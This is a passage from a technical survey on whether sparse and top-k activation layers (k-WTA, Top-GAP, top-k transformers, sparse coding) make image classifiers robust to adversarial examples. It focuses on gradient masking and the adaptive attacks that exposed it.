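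k-WTA usually replaces ReLU, the common activation function that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Nothing else in the network has to change, and finding the $k$ largest values adds little computation. Networks with a ratio of 0.2 or less do learn slowly, because each image trains only a small part of the network. Xiao and colleagues therefore start with a larger ratio and lower it in small steps, with two passes over the training data after each step.

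### Why the output jumps

A layer of three units with $k=1$ and values (3.00, 2.98, 1.00) outputs (3.00, 0, 0). If a small change to the image turns the values into (2.98, 3.00, 1.00), the layer outputs (0, 3.00, 0). Changing each value by at most 0.02 therefore moves the whole output to another unit.

The next layer can magnify this. If one of its units gives the three inputs weights of 2, −1 and 0, that unit's weighted sum drops from 6.00 to −3.00. ReLU would have kept all three values, and the sum would have dropped only from 3.02 to 2.96.

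ReLU switches units off too, but a unit's value is zero at the moment it switches, so nothing jumps. In a k-WTA layer, the two units that trade places have the same value $x^*$ at that moment, and this value is generally not zero. If unit $j$ replaces unit $i$, the sums in the next layer jump by

$$(W_j-W_i)\,x^*,$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights on the connections leaving the two units. In the example, the jump is (−1 − 2) × 2.99, or −8.97.

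A smaller sparsity ratio makes the jumps larger, because the $k$-th largest value is higher when $k$ is small. If a layer's values followed a normal distribution centred on zero, $x^*$ would be about 0.84 standard deviations at a ratio of 0.2 and 1.28 at a ratio of 0.1. At a ratio of 0.5 it would be close to zero, and the layer would behave much like ReLU. Sparsity and discontinuity therefore increase together, so a table of accuracies at different ratios cannot show which one causes an improvement.

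### Frequent jumps for the attacker, few for training

As long as the set of active units stays the same, a k-WTA network is a linear function of the image. The gradient is correct for that linear piece but gives no information about the next one. If the pieces are small enough, an attacker who follows the gradient leaves the current piece almost immediately.

The first theorem of Xiao and colleagues concerns the size of these pieces. It covers a single layer of $l$ units with random weights, as at the start of training, and an input $x$ of $m$ numbers. Multiplying $x$ by a positive constant multiplies every unit's value by the same constant and leaves their order unchanged, so only the part of a change perpendicular to $x$ matters. Call its length $d$. If

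$$\frac{d^2}{\|x\|_2^2}\ge\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad l\ge C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

for a suitable constant $C$, then with probability very close to 1, every such change alters the set of active units. In a wider layer, smaller changes are enough. Halving $d$ divides $\beta$ by four, so the layer has to be a little more than four times as wide.

The required width is far larger than that of real networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they are typically around 0.5 and an attacker changes each by 8/255, $\beta$ is at most about 0.004. With a sparsity ratio of 0.1, the expression after $C$ then exceeds 100 million. But this guarantee covers all possible changes at once. For any single change, the proof requires a width only on the order of $1/(\gamma\beta)$, which is a few thousand here, so the constant jumps in real k-WTA networks are unsurprising.

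The theorem shows that the set of active units will change, but not whether the network's answer stays correct, so it does not rule out adversarial examples. A jump in the output can lead to a wrong class, and an image that fools the network is an adversarial example whether or not it can be found by following a gradient. Xiao and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples always exist in highly accurate networks, and wanted those in their own network to be "evasive rather than eliminated".

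The second theorem addresses whether the jumps also ruin training, which follows gradients with respect to the weights instead of the image. In a sufficiently wide layer, any two training images that are not multiples of each other will very probably activate entirely separate sets of units, so training could adjust the weights for one image without disturbing the others. Complete separation is impossible at the ratios used in the experiments. For example, if a tenth of the units are active, at most ten images can have separate sets. Xiao and colleagues accept that the sets overlap in practice, but only weakly.

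Averaging is probably the more important reason that training works. A small change in the weights switches units on or off for only a few images, and the training loss sums over all images, so it changes smoothly. PGD uses the gradient at one image at a time, but an attacker can average too.

### The reported robustness

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, or 8/255. They used four gradient attacks, including PGD, and a black-box attack:

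| Training | Activation function | Accuracy on unaltered images | Lowest accuracy under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, ratio 0.2 | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, ratio 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

Tramèr and colleagues quote the last figure as 50.0%. k-WTA also outperformed ReLU with two other forms of adversarial training and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, k-WTA with a ratio of 0.1 raised the lowest accuracy after adversarial training from 42.7% to 56.9%.

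Sparser networks were more robust only down to a ratio of about 0.1, below which accuracy fell sharply on both unaltered and attacked images. Xiao and colleagues explain this peak by two opposing effects. A smaller ratio makes the jumps larger, but in a layer of fixed width it also spaces them further apart, which leaves the attacker longer stretches with a usable gradient. Both effects change how easily an attacker can find adversarial examples, but neither makes them rarer.

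They also checked whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones, a known symptom of masking. They transferred adversarial examples made on VGG19, a different standard network, to the ordinarily trained k-WTA network, which still classified 62.6% of them correctly. Examples made on an independently trained copy of the k-WTA network were also less effective than the gradient attacks, so the symptom seemed to be absent.

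Xiao et al. did not consider BPDA a serious threat to k-WTA either. They knew of no smooth function that could replace k-WTA in the backward pass, and they expected the errors of any approximation to build up quickly from layer to layer.

### The averaging attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA because a defence that worked by deliberately destroying the gradient would contradict the accepted view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw. They found several weaknesses in the original tests. The attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted. Two of them minimise the Euclidean length of the change, although the limit applied to each pixel value separately. Most seriously, the tests omitted attacks that query the network directly and use no gradients. Transferred examples are a poor substitute, since even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and so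 can hardly refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, let alone one of 13%.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly without rising reliably, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the network's output while moving an image in a random direction. The curve had nearly flat stretches separated by jumps, even though the image changed by at most 0.1% of the pixel range, about a quarter of one colour level. A PGD step of one colour level could therefore cross several jumps that can't be predicted from the gradient at the starting point.

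Pintor and colleagues later proposed an automatic check for this kind of problem. It draws 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and computes the average relative change in the loss,

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at the $i$-th point, with $V$ capped at 1. If $V$ is 10% or more, the tester should average over random perturbations before relying on gradients.

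Tramèr and colleagues did just that. At each of 100 steps, they drew 20,000 random perturbations from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8/255. At this scale, which matches the perturbation limit, the individual jumps blur together and the overall trend of the loss becomes visible. The perturbations came in pairs, $x+\delta_j$ and $x-\delta_j$. The formula in their paper averages the gradients at these points:

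$$g(x)\propto\sum_j\big[\nabla_xL(x+\delta_j)+\nabla_xL(x-\delta_j)\big].$$

The text around the formula, however, describes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss, which would be

$$g(x)\propto\sum_j\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j.$$

In this second version, each pair pushes the estimate towards whichever of its two points has the higher loss.

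Averaged gradients and differences in the loss estimate the same quantity for a smooth network, but not for a network with jumps, because the gradients leave out the jumps. Suppose that in some direction the loss falls with a slope of −20 but jumps up by 1 after every 0.01. The gradient is −20 wherever it exists, so the average of any number of gradients is also −20. But over each 0.01 the loss falls by 0.2 and rises by 1, so the overall slope is +80. Loss differences capture this trend, while averaged gradients have the wrong sign. Anyone repeating the attack should therefore use loss differences, and the paper's wording suggests that Tramèr and colleagues did too.

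The attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. It takes a lot of compute, with two million evaluations per image. The network contains no randomness, so each successful attack is repeatable.

A much cheaper attack is enough to do most of the damage. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained k-WTA network in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the AutoAttack suite. The results for its four attacks were:

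| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.3% |
| Tuned PGD, standard loss | 40.0% |
| Tuned PGD, alternative loss | 32.3% |
| FAB, a gradient attack that seeks the nearest class boundary | 79.3% |
| Square Attack, random search without gradients | 20.4% |
| All four together | 18.5% |

FAB did not fool the network on any additional images. Square Attack, with at most 5,000 queries per image, was more effective than every gradient attack. Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks without randomness under a limit on the change to each pixel, and k-WTA was the only one on which Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. Xiao and colleagues had looked for this symptom of gradient masking using transferred examples and had not found it.

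Yet 18.5% is far above the 0.16% that remained after the averaging attack, so a standard suite can greatly overestimate robustness even when one of its attacks needs no gradients. This is another reason for caution about the LWTA networks, because Panousis and colleagues offered AutoAttack results as their main evidence.

### How k-WTA undid adversarial training

Adversarial training normally gives real protection. After such training, Xiao and colleagues' ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under attack, and Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.0% under AutoAttack. With k-WTA, the corresponding figure is 0.16%, so changing the activation function removed nearly all the benefit of the training.

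The likely reason is that the attack used in training was too weak. The jumps in a k-WTA network keep PGD from finding the most harmful changes, so it returns images that are hardly worse than randomly altered ones. Training makes the network robust to those images, but not to the harmful changes, which never appear in its training data. Later tests with the same kind of attack also miss these changes, so their results look good.

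Tramèr and colleagues found this in many of the defences they studied: the combination with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone.

A network trained against a weak attack can fail completely against a stronger one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) demonstrates this on CIFAR-10 with networks that use ordinary activation functions rather than k-WTA. One network, trained on single-step adversarial examples with a limit of 16/255, correctly classified 71.0% of unaltered images and 77.0% of images that the single-step attack had altered by up to 8/255. Its accuracy fell to zero under 25 steps of PGD with the same 8/255 limit. A network trained against seven steps of PGD at 16/255 kept 33.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

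Gomes also measured the loss along the gradient direction. In a network with masked gradients, the loss rose steeply close to the image and then fell just as steeply, so a large step in that direction achieved little. The single-step network had developed this shape during training, because a network can score well on the altered images by making the attack that produces them less effective. In a k-WTA network, the gradients are already a poor guide for an attack before training starts. Training may make them worse, but the published tests do not separate its effect from that of the architecture.

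It is also unclear how robust a k-WTA network would be if it were trained against an attack that works. The averaging attack is far too slow to repeat for every image throughout training. A faster search without gradients might be feasible, and would give a fairer test of k-WTA combined with adversarial training.

### Attackers who cannot see the weights

A defence that fails against white-box attackers might still be useful against weaker ones. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested k-WTA and eight other defences against an attacker who does not know the weights. The attacker has some of the training images and queries the defended network to label them. The attacker then trains a small ReLU network on these labelled images to imitate the defended one, makes adversarial examples against the imitation, and uses them to attack the defended network.

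The strongest method for making these examples against the undefended network was MIM, a relative of PGD that carries over part of its direction from earlier steps. On CIFAR-10, it left the following accuracies:

| Share of training images the attacker has | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
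| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

k-WTA did not help at any strength, and with a quarter or more of the training images the attacker did considerably better against it than against the undefended network. When the attacker had all the training images with their original labels but could not query the network, the two were equally vulnerable, at 38.4% and 38.5%.

Mahmood and colleagues describe k-WTA as about the same as no defence or slightly worse. They attribute its deficit on CIFAR-10 to the k-WTA network's lower accuracy on unaltered images, which they put down to differences between two software libraries. But that accuracy was only 5.3 percentage points lower, which can hardly account for a gap of about 25 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images. Against the strongest attacker, the undefended network's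 accuracy fell to 11.1% and the k-WTA network's to 6.3%. It is therefore hard to say how much of the larger gap on CIFAR-10 comes from k-WTA itself.

Tramèr and colleagues had suggested that k-WTA could add adversarial examples that an ordinary network does not have, because fluctuations in the k-WTA network's output may occasionally produce a wrong class where the ordinary network would be confidently correct. The results of Mahmood and colleagues are compatible with this idea but do not test it directly.

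The imitation's success also weakens the argument against smooth approximations. Xiao and colleagues expected errors to build up because they imagined replacing k-WTA separately in every layer. The imitation replaces the whole network at once, so only its outputs need to be similar. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a smooth replacement for k-WTA itself would allow a direct gradient attack. They also asked whether adversarial examples made on a less sparse k-WTA network, which has milder fluctuations, would transfer to a sparser one, as examples made on an unpruned network transferred to SAP.

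*Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, still lists k-WTA as a function for improving adversarial robustness, and its entry mentions none of the attacks.

### Sparsity without jumps

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero even though the network stayed just as sparse, with one unit in ten active. That degree of activation sparsity evidently did not protect an ordinarily trained network, and the 13.1% reported earlier came from the discontinuity. Discontinuity may also explain some of the modest gain that Panousis and colleagues found with LWTA blocks in which the largest unit always wins, since these blocks also switch abruptly.

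The results do not show that sparsity itself reduces robustness. With standard training, a ReLU network also has 0% accuracy under strong attack, so a sparse network could not have done worse. After adversarial training the difference was large, but the failure of PGD during training is enough to explain it.

A layer can be just as sparse without jumps in its output if it subtracts the largest inactive value from every value it keeps. With $k=1$, (3.00, 2.98, 1.00) becomes (0.02, 0, 0), and (2.98, 3.00, 1.00) becomes (0, 0.02, 0). The first unit's output shrinks to zero before the second unit's output starts to grow, so small changes to the image have small effects. PGD would have a better chance of finding adversarial examples in such a network during training and testing. Comparing this network with a k-WTA network of the same sparsity ratio, and with a ReLU network, would show whether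 sparsity contributes to robustness without the jumps.

The same problem can arise in vision networks that keep only their top $k$ units to make them easier to interpret, not to defend against attacks. The set of active units can change just as abruptly in these networks, so if one withstands PGD, a tester should also attack it using loss differences and random search before concluding that sparsity made it robust.

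## Top-k constraints added to make vision networks interpretable

Researchers have added top-k rules to vision networks to make their predictions easier to interpret, and reported that these networks also resist attacks better. They did not intend these rules to ruin the gradient, as k-WTA was meant to, and some of the rules cannot produce k-WTA's jumps. The evidence for robustness is limited. Top-GAP, the best documented of these networks, kept 51.7% accuracy under a short attack but only 31.3% under a longer one. A top-k version of the transformer has been tested only against noise. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on any of these networks.

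### A few units for each class

In *TopKConv*, Eigen and Sadovnik (2021) argued that more interpretable networks should also be more robust, because they can rely on features that people understand. They built on Dynamic-K, an interpretability method that Sun, Ravi and Singh introduced in *Adaptive Activation Thresholding*.

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes a score for each class by adding up a contribution from every unit, which is the unit's activation $X_i$ times a weight $W_i^c$ for class $c$. Dynamic-K adds up only the $K$ largest contributions:

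$$Y_c=\max_{R}\sum_i R_i\,W_i^c X_i,\qquad R_i\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_i R_i\le K.$$

Each class has its own set of selected units, which changes from image to image. Sun and colleagues illustrate the intended benefit with a toy network that has units for keyboards, screens and remote controls. Ordinary training pushes the weights for "laptop" and "TV" apart, so a visible screen may count against "laptop". With Dynamic-K, "laptop" is represented half by the keyboard unit and half by the screen unit.

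Interpretability was measured with Network Dissection, which compares the places where a unit is active with regions of the image that people have labelled, and names the unit after the concept that overlaps most. On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, a smaller $K$ gave higher overlap scores. Accuracy was 53.7% for the ordinary network, 53.6% with $K=5$ and 27.8% with $K=1$. More than 95% of the classes could be described with five concepts or fewer. The class for natural canals, for example, combined water, dam, castle and sea. Some descriptions were less convincing, such as that of "airplane cabin", where one of the three strongest units was labelled "laundromat".

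TopKConv applies the same idea to convolutional layers by suppressing all but a limited number of input channels for each output map. According to the abstract, TopKConv and Dynamic-K together significantly increased accuracy under attack, without adversarial training and without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The abstract includes no measurement of interpretability apart from sparsity. It also omits the attacks used, the perturbation limit and the size of the gain, so the robustness claim can't be checked for signs of gradient masking. Xiao and colleagues also initially reported a large gain without adversarial training for k-WTA.

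Dynamic-K, however, avoids k-WTA's jumps because it ranks units after applying the weights, whereas k-WTA ranks them before. When two units trade places in Dynamic-K's ranking, their contributions to the class score are equal, so the sum stays the same. For example, if the contributions change from (3.00, 2.98, 1.00) to (2.98, 3.00, 1.00) and $K=1$, the score is 3.00 both times. TopKConv would also avoid jumps if it ranked the weighted contributions separately at each position, but it could jump if it ranked channels by their overall strength.

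### A few positions in the image

Convolutional networks usually end with a coarse grid of features, which they average over all positions, including the background. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, replaced this average. Their network combines features from several layers into a finer grid, for instance 56 × 56 positions instead of 7 × 7, with a separate map for each class. The score for class $c$ is the mean of the $k$ largest values in its map,

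$$s_c=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}X_{(i),c},$$

where $X_{(1),c}$ is the largest value, $X_{(2),c}$ the next largest, and so on. With $k=1$ the network uses only the strongest position, and with $k$ equal to the number of positions it computes the ordinary average. The training loss also includes a penalty on the absolute values in the maps, which pushes positions the network doesn't need towards zero. The maps then serve as heatmaps of where the network found its evidence.

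Explanations have no ground truth, so Nieradzik and colleagues used proxy measures. On a set of bird photographs, they measured the overlap between the heatmap and the bird's outline, calculated as their shared area divided by their combined area. For ResNet-18, this overlap rose from 0.268, using a standard heatmap method on the ordinary network, to 0.435. They also measured how strongly the input pixels influence the centre of the map compared with its corner. The difference rose from 0.092 to 0.529, which is consistent with the network ignoring the background. Some of this increase may come from the finer grid, since a corner cell in a 7 × 7 grid covers much more of the image. The penalty alone produced almost the same difference, 0.512, but accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 69% for the full method.

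For the attacks on CIFAR-10, they used a limit of 8/255 and no adversarial training:

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top-GAP | 95.1% | 51.7% | 31.3% | 34.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the 20-step result. For comparison, Nieradzik and colleagues cite a network of the same architecture, trained on single-step adversarial examples, that kept 47.6% accuracy under a 50-step attack. That network classified only 81% of unaltered images correctly.

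### Are Top-GAP's gradients masked?

Nieradzik and colleagues argue that their gains need not come from masked gradients, because the network withstood Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fairly well. Misleading gradients cannot hinder this attack, but its random search can fail for other reasons, such as too few queries, so the accuracy measured under it is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. k-WTA networks also kept some accuracy under Square Attack but almost none under the averaging attack.

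The usual warning signs give a mixed picture:

| Warning sign | Top-GAP on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps | Present: 20 points lower after 50 steps than after 20, with no longer run reported |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Present at 20 steps, absent at 50 |
| Huge perturbations leave some accuracy | Not tested |

The most serious problem is that accuracy falls between 20 and 50 steps. The 20-step attack had therefore not converged, and nothing suggests that the 50-step attack had. The table also lists accuracy under each attack separately, although an image is robust only if it survives all of them. From these figures, the share of images that survive both the 50-step attack and Square Attack could be anywhere from zero to 31.3%.

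If the gradients are masked, a likely cause is that they pass only through the selected positions, which make up 2% of each map with $k=64$ and a 56 × 56 grid. An attacker might be able to raise the score of a wrong class by strengthening the position ranked 65th, but the gradient through that position is zero until it enters the top 64. PGD would then make slow progress as new positions enter the top 64, which would fit the drop between 20 and 50 steps. No published experiment tests this explanation. Jumps in the pooling layer are not the cause, because the mean of the $k$ largest values changes smoothly when two positions trade places, as the sum does in Dynamic-K.

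An adaptive attack could use BPDA and, in the backward pass, replace the top-k rule with the ordinary average over all positions. It should also run for hundreds of steps, restart from several random points and try more than one loss function. The tester should fix $k$ beforehand, because Nieradzik and colleagues tried values from 64 to 2,048 and reported only the best result for each measure.

Results on other datasets were weaker. With a limit of 1/255 and 40 steps of PGD, the Top-GAP version of ResNet-18 kept 5.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 11.1% on the bird photographs. This limit is closer to the one on CIFAR-10 than it looks, because a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. By the square-root estimate from the first section, changing each value by one level does about as much damage as changing each by seven levels on CIFAR-10. Even so, both accuracies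 are far below 31.3%. The penalty alone gave 6% on the bird photographs, so about half of the gain there doesn't depend on the top-k rule.

Nieradzik and colleagues used attacks mainly to show that their network focuses less on the background, not to match adversarially trained networks. In one test, they changed only the bird or only the background by one colour level, using a single gradient step. Attacking the bird was more successful than attacking the background by 6.5 percentage points in the Top-GAP version of ResNet-18, compared with 2.2 points in the ordinary version. They also report accuracy gains on unusual images, for example from 20.6% to 23.6% on sketches, but these results measure generalisation and involve no attacker.

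*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) describes a layer that, like Top-GAP, selects the $K$ strongest responses in each channel, but it keeps them in place and sets the others to zero instead of averaging the selected responses. Unlike in Top-GAP, the next layer can therefore weight two positions differently, and its output can jump when one replaces the other among the $K$ strongest, as in k-WTA.

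### Ordinary transformers become sparse by themselves

Transformers can develop sparse activations without any top-k rule. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) studied the wide layer that follows the attention step in each transformer block, which has 3,072 units in the models they mainly used. In T5, a language model, about half of these units were active before training. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. In a vision transformer (ViT), the average was 6.3%. Different units were active at different times. In one T5 layer, 93.5% of the units were active less than a tenth of the time, but none was always inactive. Deeper and wider models had a smaller share of active units.

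These figures depend on ReLU, which outputs exact zeros. Vision transformers normally use a smoother function. Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

When Li and colleagues trained the vision transformer on random labels, or on images of random pixels, in every layer fewer than 10% of the units were active, so structure in the data cannot be the only cause of the sparsity. With an endless supply of random images and labels, which the model could not memorise, the share rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers, still far below the half that were active at the start of training. They suspect that the training process is responsible. For a simplified network at the start of training, they proved that lowering the activation of any active unit in the layer before the output reduces the loss on average. The proof doesn't cover later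 steps, when the weights already depend on the labels.

### A stricter rule, tested on noise

Li and colleagues then built a top-k transformer, which applies ReLU in the wide layer, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Their aim was to save computation, but they also tested what they called robustness. They trained an ordinary vision transformer and one with $k=128$, about 4% of the units, on ImageNet:

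| Measure | Ordinary | Top-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 39.5% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Calibration error | 8.4% | 7.5% |

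Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, and shot noise resembles the grain in photographs taken in poor light. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When 80% of the training labels were random, the ordinary model's test accuracy started to fall after about 45,000 training steps as the model memorised the wrong labels, while the top-128 model's accuracy kept improving until the end of training.

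Sparser activations helped with random noise by two to three percentage points and with wrong training labels by up to five, but none of these measures is adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues report no attack on the model, so masking is not yet an issue, but the results also don't show how the model would handle noise chosen to fool it.

PGD might work better on this transformer than on a k-WTA network. If 6.3% of the 3,072 units are active on average, that is about 194 units, and keeping only the top 128 removes roughly the weakest third of them. When one unit replaces another in the top 128, both have fairly low activations, so the resulting jump is small. When 128 or fewer units are active, the rule removes nothing. Running standard AutoAttack, then the averaging attack as a check, would be a simple first experiment.

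### Flat minima and sparse gradients

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed that this natural sparsity develops because training favours a kind of robustness inside the network. They start from the observation that training on small random batches tends to end in flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Changing an early layer's weights alters the features that later layers receive, so if the loss still hardly rises, the later layers must tolerate the altered features. They call this tolerance implicit adversarial robustness.

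They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian $H_\theta$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a network that has learned its training data well,

$$\operatorname{tr}(H_\theta)\approx\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2^2,$$

so in a flat minimum the gradients on individual training examples are small. For the features $x$ entering a layer with weights $K$, the gradient is

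$$\nabla_x L=K^\top(g\odot\gamma).$$

Here $g$ lists how strongly the loss depends on each unit's activation, $\gamma$ lists the slopes of the activation function at those units, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A unit with slope zero contributes nothing to the gradient, so having many such units is one way to make the gradient small.

The gradient could also be small because $g$ or $K$ is small, or because the product $g\odot\gamma$ points in a direction that $K^\top$ shrinks. Peng and colleagues try to rule these out. Transformer weights tend to grow during training, and $g$ also grew in their vision transformers. They also found that most nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix involved differ by a factor of at most 100, which leaves few directions in which it could shrink the product drastically.

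According to this theory, training favours sparse gradients, and sparse activations are a side effect. With ReLU the two coincide, because an inactive unit's output and slope are both zero. They differ with a function such as $\max(z,0)+1$, where an inactive unit has slope zero but outputs 1, so every activation is nonzero although most slopes may be zero. Peng and colleagues designed unusual activation functions to separate the two effects and found that training produced sparse gradients even when this made the activations less sparse. The distinction also matters for interpretability, because a unit that outputs 1 when inactive is not sparse in the usual sense, even though one could subtract the constant.

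The theory gives little reason to expect resistance to altered images. Changing a shared weight alters many features together, whereas an attacker can change each pixel independently. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that weight changes therefore cannot reproduce all pixel changes, and consider the problem especially severe in convolutional networks, where a small filter produces a large feature map. Part of the proof also relies on a modified layer with an extra adjustable bias for each incoming feature. In an ordinary layer, the term that links flat minima to feature gradients disappears. Their result for transformers also assumes training with random perturbations.

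Small gradients are weak evidence of robustness. They describe the loss very close to an image, not at a distance of 8/255, and gradient masking can also make them small. Peng and colleagues expect a sparse network to be flat only locally, with different units active in other regions. Convolutional networks such as ResNets also naturally develop some activation sparsity, but the ordinary ResNet in the Top-GAP experiments fell to 0% accuracy under PGD.

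### Related results up to 2026

There appear to be no re-evaluations of TopKConv, Top-GAP or the top-k transformer from 2025 or 2026, but related experiments suggest what such tests might find.

Making features sparser seems to add little to a network that is already robust. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modified adversarially trained networks by removing small deviations of the features from their mean. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.7% to 75.3%. Part of this small gain could come from weakened attacks, because the operation also removes the gradient wherever it removes a deviation completely. Top-GAP's apparent gain of more than 30 points without adversarial training is far larger, which is another reason to distrust it.

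Removing units altogether can make a network less robust. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that pushes whole units towards zero for all images. Robust accuracy fell from 38.3% with no penalty to 11.1% with the strongest one, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.0% to 82.9%. The result may not apply to a top-k rule, which leaves every unit available for some images.

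The largest activations may matter most for robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied the few activations that grow far larger than all others in many ordinary networks. For a ReLU unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the features $x$ lie at a distance of

$$\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

from the point where the unit switches on or off. A very large entry in $x$ usually increases this distance, so small changes to the input switch fewer units and the network behaves more simply around each image. In several kinds of network, these activations appeared during training together with higher accuracy under AutoAttack.

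To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, whereas removing four random activations lowered it only to 38.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the drop under attack may reflect general damage to the network. A top-k rule keeps the largest activations and removes the small ones. Li and colleagues also apply theirs in a different part of each transformer block from the one tested here. The experiment is therefore a reason to check whether a particular top-k rule preserves these very large activations, but it doesn't show that such rules improve robustness.

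## Sparse coding layers

A sparse coding layer represents its input as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. Like a top-k layer, it leaves most units at zero, and a person can interpret a unit by looking at its pattern. Unlike a top-k layer, its output changes continuously with its input. When a single sparse coding layer is followed by a linear classifier, sufficiently small perturbations provably cannot change the prediction. Deep networks with sparse coding layers have no comparable guarantee, and most of them failed against attacks that took the sparse layer into account.

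### A few patterns from a dictionary

Write an image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, and let $D$ be a matrix with $p$ columns, each of which is a pattern of Euclidean length 1. The layer looks for a code $z$, a list of $p$ numbers, that solves

$$\varphi(x)=\arg\min_z\ \tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small if the patterns, weighted by the code, add up to something close to the image. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. Weak entries are exactly zero in the solution, because making them nonzero would increase this penalty by more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a less faithful reconstruction.

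If the patterns are perpendicular to one another, the solution is simple. For a two-pixel image with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and $\lambda=0.3$, the layer moves each pixel value towards zero by 0.3 and stops at zero, an operation called soft thresholding. The image (1.00, 0.10) gets the code (0.70, 0). If an attacker changes the image to (1.05, 0.15), the code becomes (0.75, 0). The same unit is active, and the change to the second pixel doesn't affect the code. The second unit becomes active only when its pixel exceeds 0.30, and its output then grows from zero, so the code doesn't jump as it does in k-WTA.

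An ordinary ReLU layer can do this too. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey, 2021) explains that ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda$ is soft thresholding for codes without negative entries. But a ReLU layer and sparse coding give different outputs when patterns overlap. Suppose $\lambda = 0.3$, two unit-length patterns have an inner product of 0.8, and the image is identical to the first. The ReLU layer outputs (0.7, 0.5), because the image resembles both patterns. Sparse coding outputs (0.7, 0), because the first pattern already represents most of what the second could. Computing the sparse code generally takes several iterations.

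### The encoder gap

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, based their guarantee on how far the inactive units are from becoming active. The part of the image that the code leaves unexplained is the residual, $x-D\varphi(x)$. At the solution, the inner product of an active pattern with the residual has an absolute value of exactly $\lambda$. For an inactive pattern it is at most $\lambda$. The encoder gap $\tau_s(x)$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest of the $p$ numbers

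$$\lambda-\big|D_i^\top\big(x-D\varphi(x)\big)\big|.$$

At least $p-s$ patterns are therefore $\tau_s$ or more away from becoming active. In the two-pixel example, the residual is (0.30, 0.10), the two numbers are 0 and 0.20, and $\tau_1=0.20$.

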